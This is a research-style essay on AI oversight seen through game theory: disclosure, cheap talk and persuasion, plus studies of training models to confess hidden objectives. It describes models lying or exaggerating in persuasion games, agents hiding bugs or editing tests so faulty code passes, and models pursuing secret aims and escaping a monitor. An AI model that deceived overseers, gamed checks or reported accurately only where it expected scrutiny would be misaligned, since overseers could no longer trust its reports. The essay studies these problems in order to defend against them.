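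Receivers lowered their estimates only slightly for attributes that the sender left out. In the games with 24 attributes, senders omitted much more, yet Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini barely lowered their estimates. The human receivers were similarly lenient, but the models' leniency may not have been a mistake. Because every claim lowered the sender's payoff, a sender could reasonably leave out a good attribute that was not worth mentioning. For some attributes the sender also gained from an accurate estimate, so an omission did not suggest that the true value was either high or low. Testing whether the receivers were too lenient would require comparing their estimates with the true values of the omitted attributes, as Jin and colleagues did for unreported numbers.

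Models seem to reason better about evidence they see than about evidence that is missing. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, showed models evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey and asked how likely guilt was. The larger models' answers roughly followed Bayes' rule without instructions to do so. But the models eventually saw all the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show what they would infer from missing evidence.

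In MixTalk, the form of dishonesty depended on what the receiver could check. The researchers replayed the game between Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver under two other sets of rules. When the receiver could check nothing and claims were free, Grok fabricated and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of anything Grok mentioned, Grok almost stopped fabricating and left out unfavorable attributes instead. The receiver was most accurate with full verification and least accurate with none. The comparison involves only one pair of models, and making claims free would by itself encourage a sender to make more of them. Still, the results match the theory's predictions for hard evidence and cheap talk. An overseer that improves its checks should expect fewer false claims and more omissions, so it needs to look more closely for what is missing.

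GPT-4.1 mini never lied in these games, though it left out about half of what mattered to its payoff. It scored 0.47 as a sender, compared with 0.53 for the most successful model, so lying gained the other models little at best.

### What a stated payoff leaves out

In cheap talk, people and models both tend to reveal more than they would in equilibrium, and with hard evidence both seem to infer little from what is left out. They differ in how well they predict the other side. The Harvard senders estimated receivers' guesses accurately, whereas gpt-oss-120b badly misjudged the user in the Confidence Game. People also improved when they saw their own mistakes, while the models mostly started each game with no memory of earlier ones and could learn from them only through the prompt. These comparisons are across different games, which also differed in payoffs, instructions and time to learn.

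A deeper difference is that the people played for money they could keep, while the models' payoffs existed only as text in a prompt. A model that reports truthfully despite a stated bias may have a habit of honesty or may not be trying to earn the payoff, and a model that lies may be pursuing an aim of its own or playing the part the prompt describes. MixTalk told its senders that they must be persuasive. Casey and colleagues gave no such instruction, but their scores still made the situation a game, and models may have learned from human writing that bluffing is acceptable in games.

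Prompts can also change how a model responds as a receiver. Cheng and colleagues found that large models could follow prompts describing biased reasoning, such as giving too little weight to new evidence. A game played under such a prompt therefore shows what a model can do in an assigned role, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do without one.

An agent that had acquired an aim in training would pose a harder problem. Nobody would have written the size of its bias into a prompt, so the overseer could not look it up. The overseer could still check some of the agent's work and estimate how far its reports usually exceed the truth, even without knowing what the agent wants. But if the agent could tell which work the overseer would check, it could report that work accurately and exaggerate the rest, which would make the estimate too low.

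## What training does to an agent's reports

Training rewards some of an agent's reports more than others, which can give the agent an aim such as winning approval. Unlike the sender in the theory, an agent in training doesn't have to work out how the receiver will respond. It tries many reports, and those that earn more reward become more likely. This process can lead to the same outcome as careful reasoning, but it can also stop before reaching it or never settle.

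### Unraveling by trial and error

In the earlier example with qualities of 1 to 5, the agent starts training by usually staying silent and occasionally proving its quality at random. As long as silence earns the average of 3, the agent learns to prove its 4s and 5s more often and to stay silent about its 1s and 2s.

If the overseer lowers the reward for silence as the undisclosed work gets worse, proving a 3 starts to bring more reward than silence, and finally so does proving a 2. Training then reaches the same result as the chain of reasoning, although neither side has thought about the other.

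The last step may never happen, because training can reinforce only what the agent tries. By the time proving a 2 would increase its reward, the agent has spent most of its training learning not to do it. If a fifth of its work is a 2 and it now proves only one 2 in 10,000, it will prove a 2 about once in 50,000 reports. Another 20,000 reports would probably not include one. The overseer can help by requiring evidence on a random share of the training tasks, so that the agent experiences the reward for providing it.

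Unraveling also stalls if the reward for silence doesn't fall. Developers often score outputs with a reward model, a program trained on examples to predict how people would score them. If those people overlooked missing evidence, the reward model probably won't penalize it. The reward for silence then stays at 3, the agent keeps hiding its 1s and 2s, and the expected loss stays at 1, as with any overseer that ignores omissions. An overseer who gives 1 for silence from the beginning avoids both problems, because proving any quality from 2 upwards then earns more reward than silence from the start, and the agent never learns to avoid it.

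### Programs that learn to talk

If an agent reports a 5 and proves it, the overseer credits it with a 5 the first time. An unverifiable message has no effect until the overseer has learned what it means, and the overseer can't learn that until the agent uses the message consistently. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that when training ends with the overseer ignoring the agent's messages, it has converged to a babbling equilibrium. A better optimizer would not help, because the agent and the overseer need something that steers them to a different equilibrium.

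Very simple programs can learn to communicate. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two of them play Crawford and Sobel's game. The state was one of six evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The sender chose one of six messages, which had no meaning at first, and the receiver chose one of eleven actions. Each program kept an estimate of the reward from each choice in each situation. After each round, it moved the relevant estimate a tenth of the way toward the reward it had just received. It usually made the choice with the highest estimate and experimented less over time.

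The researchers ran the game 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. Every run settled, typically in fewer than a million rounds, and most ended in an equilibrium or very close to one. The sender conveyed less as its bias grew. Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, the programs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next best. Above 0.3, they reached the babbling equilibrium, which is the only one at those levels.

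Complete honesty is an equilibrium at biases below 0.1, because the states are far enough apart, but the programs reached it only when the bias was almost zero. More experimentation brought them closer to the best equilibrium. In a variation where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver ended up slightly worse off than if it had ignored every message. Condorelli and Furlan had no convincing explanation for this.

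In the main version of the game, these learners conveyed no more information than equilibrium allows, whereas people and prompted language models conveyed more in similar games. Unlike these learners, a language model starts out with habits of honest speech. The simulations suggest that enough training for approval could remove those habits, but they can't show how quickly.

### A language that never settles

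*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) pairs the learning sender with a more capable receiver that always knows the sender's current policy and responds optimally. When the two have the same interests, babbling breaks down by itself. Suppose the sender happens to use one message slightly more often when quality is 0.8. The receiver's best response to that message then moves slightly toward 0.8. This benefits the sender when quality is 0.8, so it uses the message more at that quality and less when quality is very different. The message therefore comes to convey information about quality.

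Calvano and colleagues proved that, with 21 states, the sender then conveys enough to achieve at least 98 percent of the possible gain from communication. It usually falls just short of full honesty because it keeps experimenting. Since any message might be an experiment, the receiver assumes the sender's quality is slightly closer to average than reported. A sender with quality 0.1 therefore gets a response above 0.1 and learns to report something lower. As a result, senders of slightly different quality near each end of the scale tend to send the same reports.

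When the sender wants a higher response than the truth warrants, learning never settles on Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, senders with the highest qualities shared one or a few messages. Reports from the other senders were almost exact at any given moment, but the meanings of the messages kept shifting. Senders at each quality learned to copy the message of those above, until the lowest message fell out of use and senders nearer the middle took it up. Senders and receivers both did better on average than in the best equilibrium.

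An overseer could benefit from this only if it kept up with changes in the agent's reporting. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver who adapts more slowly than the sender would cause wider swings or a return to babbling. An overseer that learned what "good" meant from last month's version of an agent may misread this month's, even if nobody meant to change how the agent reports. The simulations also give a developer a reason not to prolong experimentation, since phasing it out slowly makes the sender worse off when interests differ, though it helps when they coincide.

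Ordinary language may help keep the meanings of messages stable. When Calvano and colleagues slightly penalized the sender for departing from a message's literal meaning, or made some receivers take messages literally, the learners adopted the literal vocabulary. Using literal meanings would not stop inflation, but it would make the reports easier to interpret.

### Rewarding an agent for explaining itself

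In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders objected to Christiano's idea of rewarding informative reports, because a good explanation sometimes lowers the overseer's evaluation of the action. The agent will then choose actions that are easy to explain, whether or not they are good, or actions that look good without an explanation.

Suppose a rewrite looks worth 0.8 but contains a hidden bug that makes it worth 0.2. A small patch looks worth 0.6, is actually worth 0.6, and needs no explanation. The overseer adds a bonus, w, for an explanation that gives it new information.

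| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Proposes the rewrite and says nothing | 0.8 |
| Proposes the rewrite and explains the bug | 0.2 + w |
| Proposes the patch | 0.6 |

No bonus makes the patch the agent's best choice. If w is below 0.6, the agent proposes the rewrite and hides the bug. If w is above 0.6, it still proposes the rewrite but explains the bug, so the overseer learns the truth without getting the patch.

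Saunders proposed that the overseer score each action before reading its explanation, but with all earlier explanations in mind, and give the bonus only for new information. The first time the agent proposes the rewrite and explains the bug, it earns 0.8 + w. The next time, the overseer recognizes the bug, scores the rewrite 0.2 and gives no bonus, so the agent switches to the patch. Explaining an action no longer lowers the reward for that action. The agent would still have a reason to keep quiet to protect its future rewards, so Saunders specified that each action be a separate episode, in which only the current reward counts.

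The overseer must also be able to generalize from each explanation. If learning about one bug doesn't help it spot the next, the agent can keep collecting rewards for new variations. Saunders acknowledged that an agent may learn to deceive before it learns to explain the deception, and that it will be misaligned in the meantime. He also expected training to be harder, because each kind of explanation earns its bonus only once. This may be the most serious practical difficulty, since an agent that learns by trial and error needs many repetitions. The scheme also gives its highest reward to a bad action the first time it appears, so the overseer should score such actions without carrying them out.

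Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes a way to test whether an agent would explain itself honestly. The agent processes data so that it can still recover a sensitive fact from the result but an overseer can't. It then gives the overseer a copy of its decoding program and chooses how much random noise to add to it. The amount of noise measures how much the agent holds back. Saunders expected the agent to look for encodings that only it could read.

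### Penalties too rare to learn from

Saunders's other proposal, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, relies on penalties. As with audits, a larger penalty compensates for a smaller chance of detection, which in this proposal can be very small. In Saunders's example, an agent writes an essay using a library too large for the overseer to search. The overseer compares the essay with a few randomly chosen books, and if the agent copied a passage from one of them, the agent loses far more than it could gain by copying.

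This deters an agent that calculates its expected reward, and Saunders explicitly assumes that the agent models the reward correctly. But an agent shaped by the rewards it actually receives may never experience the penalty. Suppose the overseer would catch one copied essay in 10,000. If the agent copies 1,000 times during training, there is about a 90 percent chance that the overseer never catches it, in which case training rewards copying every time. More frequent checks with smaller penalties give the same expected loss and are much easier to learn from.

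Even an agent that models the penalty correctly may respond badly when it isn't sure what counts as forbidden. Saunders notes that it might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because an essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble some existing book by accident. It would also prefer actions whose faults, if any, are hardest to find.

### A reporting policy as a commitment

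An agent's reporting habits may stay the same for months after training ends. An overseer who has tested the agent on enough known cases will know those habits and can account for them. The agent is then like a sender who has committed to a reporting policy in advance. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) worked out the best policy for such a sender. In their example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full result to a judge.

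With their numbers, 30 percent of an agent's outputs are good, and the overseer approves an output if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. Without any report, the overseer approves nothing. Suppose the agent reports every good output as good, and also a share x of the bad ones. The overseer approves outputs reported as good as long as

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) ≥ 1/2, so x ≤ 3/7

The agent does best by calling three in seven bad outputs good. It then wins approval for 60 percent of its outputs (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), and half of those are bad. Even though the overseer knows this, it can't do better by ignoring the reports.

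The table compares this policy with what the same agent would obtain if it chose each report separately.

| Type of report | Outputs approved | Correct decisions by the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0% | 70% |
| Hard evidence | 30% | 100% |
| Policy fixed in advance | 60% | 70% |

The fixed policy is the best of the three for the agent, while the overseer makes as many mistakes as it would without any reports.

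The agent gains because approval is all or nothing. If approval rose in proportion to the probability that the output is good, the average approval rate would be 0.3 whatever the agent's reporting policy. An overseer that has to make a yes-or-no decision can commit to a stricter standard. If it approves only outputs that are at least 90 percent likely to be good, the agent's best policy is to report only one bad output in 21 as good, and the overseer is right about 97 percent of the time. For this to work, the overseer must reject outputs that are only 80 percent likely to be good, even though it would prefer to approve them.

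Yes-or-no approval weakens hard evidence in a similar way. Suppose code quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the overseer merges code with an expected quality of at least 0.6. If every agent whose code is above 0.2 proves only that it is above 0.2, the average quality of their code is 0.6, and the overseer merges 80 percent of all code. Agents with better code have no reason to prove more, because their code is already approved. According to *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, when approval is yes-or-no and there are many levels of quality, an agent can generally do as well with hard evidence as with commitment. It may do worse when outputs are only good or bad, because under the policy above the agent misreports some bad outputs and admits the others, whereas an agent free to choose would never admit one. In the merging example, the overseer can avoid the problem by demanding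 proof that quality is at least 0.6.

### When training produces such a policy

Calvano and colleagues explain why ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't lead to the prosecutor's policy. When a learning sender tries a different message, the receiver doesn't notice the change and responds as usual. In the example, each bad output that the agent calls good wins approval, so training keeps raising the share of bad outputs it calls good, even above 3/7. The overseer then stops approving anything, as in cheap talk. The agent never learns to hold back, because the harm from one more false report falls on all its other reports.

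The persuasion model fits better when someone selects among whole policies after overseers have had time to adjust to each. For example, a company might release several versions of an agent and keep the one whose work customers approve most often over the following months. It would then be choosing as the prosecutor does, even if no one there intended it. When the overseer can check the claim itself, disclosure remains the better model.

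The policy must also be the same in use as in testing. Frechette (2017) presented an experiment that treats commitment as a matter of degree. The receiver sees the sender's chosen rule, but the message follows that rule only with probability ρ. Otherwise, the sender can secretly revise the message after learning the truth. In the example above, an agent free to revise always says "good". If it is free to revise on more than 3/7 of its tasks, the overseer can't trust the word and approves nothing. The agent therefore needs ρ to be at least 4/7, or about 57 percent. Above that level, it still wins approval 60 percent of the time by making the rule stricter.

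An overseer who wrongly believes the agent always follows the tested policy is worse off. If the agent follows that policy on half its tasks and reports every output as good on the rest, the overseer approves 80 percent of outputs, and fewer than 40 percent of those are good.

### Teaching a model to admit what it did

The methods described so far take the agent's aims as given and change its rewards. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, instead tried to change how a model answers when asked about itself. They wrote 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects and turned them into 770 short conversations, half with a correct answer and half with a wrong one. In each conversation, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on all the assistant's replies, including the wrong answers, so it learned to make mistakes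 and then admit them.

The tests were very different from the training. In four tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, the prompt told the model to pursue a second aim and keep it secret. In one task, the model had to book only American Airlines flights even though they were far more expensive. In another, it had to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

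The original model always denied having a hidden aim. The trained model almost always confessed when it had one, and falsely confessed in at most 1 percent of cases where it had none. A combined score for missed and false confessions, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details of the aim, depending on the task, compared with none before training. When the prompt also supplied an innocent cover story, that percentage stayed the same in three of the four tasks.

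Starting with multiple-choice questions about hidden objectives worked best, while starting with open-ended ones led to more denials. Questions about harm were less effective, partly because some of the aims, such as booking expensive flights, were undesirable but not obviously harmful.

A confession is more likely to be true when hidden aims are common. Suppose an agent confesses 97 percent of the time when it has a hidden aim and 1 percent of the time when it doesn't. If one agent in ten has a hidden aim, a confession is true about 92 percent of the time. If only one in a thousand does, a confession is true about 9 percent of the time, so the overseer should investigate before acting on it.

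The training changed what the model admitted, but the model still completed its hidden aims and escaped a monitoring program about as often as before. The prompt stated these aims, and the model reported them whether or not it had carried them out. An agent that acquired an aim in training would have no such text to consult, so it could confess the aim only if it had some privileged access to information about itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites evidence that language models have some access of this kind.

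### A separate reward for confessing

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to write a confession after the main answer. *Split Personality Training* reports that the reward for an honest confession did not depend on how well the model did the task, and that the confessions missed few cases of misbehavior.

The separation changes what the agent could lose. Suppose a coding agent earns a task reward of 1 by editing a test so that its faulty code passes. An honest confession earns a reward of h.

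| How the overseer rewards the agent | Agent hides the edit | Agent confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A confession cancels the task reward | 1 | h |
| The two rewards are separate | 1 | 1 + h |

The agent confesses only if h is above 1 when the rewards are combined, but any positive h is enough when they are separate. Keeping the rewards separate is a commitment, like the overseer's promise to give the same approval to agents that report a bug. The overseer may still reject or repair the code, but it must not let the confession reduce the agent's reward.

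An honest statement that nothing went wrong must also earn h, or the agent would gain by misbehaving and then confessing. Even then, an agent that edits the test and confesses gets 1 + h, while an agent that leaves the test alone and admits failing it gets only h. The separate reward therefore encourages the agent to disclose the edit but doesn't discourage the edit itself. To do that, the overseer needs evidence from a source other than the agent, such as a program that detects changes to test files.

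*Split Personality Training* separates the task from the confession further. Joglekar and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, trained the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, for both, so training for honesty could make the model worse at its task. *Split Personality Training* instead puts an honest persona in a small set of added weights that are switched off while the main model works, so training the persona can't alter the main model's behavior. This is like asking a second agent that may know what the first one knows but has no stake in the result.

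### Confessions that nobody can check

Rewarding honesty separately requires someone to judge whether a confession is honest. A confession of misbehavior is often easy to check because the agent can point to the line it changed, but a denial is usually as hard to check as the claim "I know of no other bug."

Suppose the judge gives a reward of h to every true confession and to every denial that it can't disprove. If it catches one false denial in ten, an agent that took a shortcut earns h by confessing and an average of 0.9h by denying. The difference is only 0.1h, so a modest reason to conceal the shortcut could outweigh it. If the judge catches no false denials, the agent earns h either way, so the reward gives it no incentive to confess. Raising the reward for confessions that the judge can't confirm would only teach the agent to confess every time, whether or not it took a shortcut.

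The agent may also learn which cases the judge can check. Training would then reward honesty in those cases but neither reward nor penalize it in the rest, where the overseer most needs the agent's reports. Choosing cases for thorough investigation at random, after the agent has confessed or denied, makes it harder for the agent to learn which ones can be checked.

Li and colleagues' method needs no judge, because they knew which of the training answers were wrong. It depends on the habit of confessing carrying over to cases where nobody knows the truth. Disclosure theory can't predict whether it will, since the agent gains nothing by confessing in those cases. The evidence that it does comes from four tasks and one model, and the researchers did not then train that model in a setting that rewarded concealment.

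A developer can also accidentally restore the link between confession and reward. If it compares two versions of an agent and releases the one that confesses to less misbehavior, it may have picked the better-behaved version or the one that hides more. To find out which, it would have to check a sample of each version's work for misbehavior that version did not confess to.
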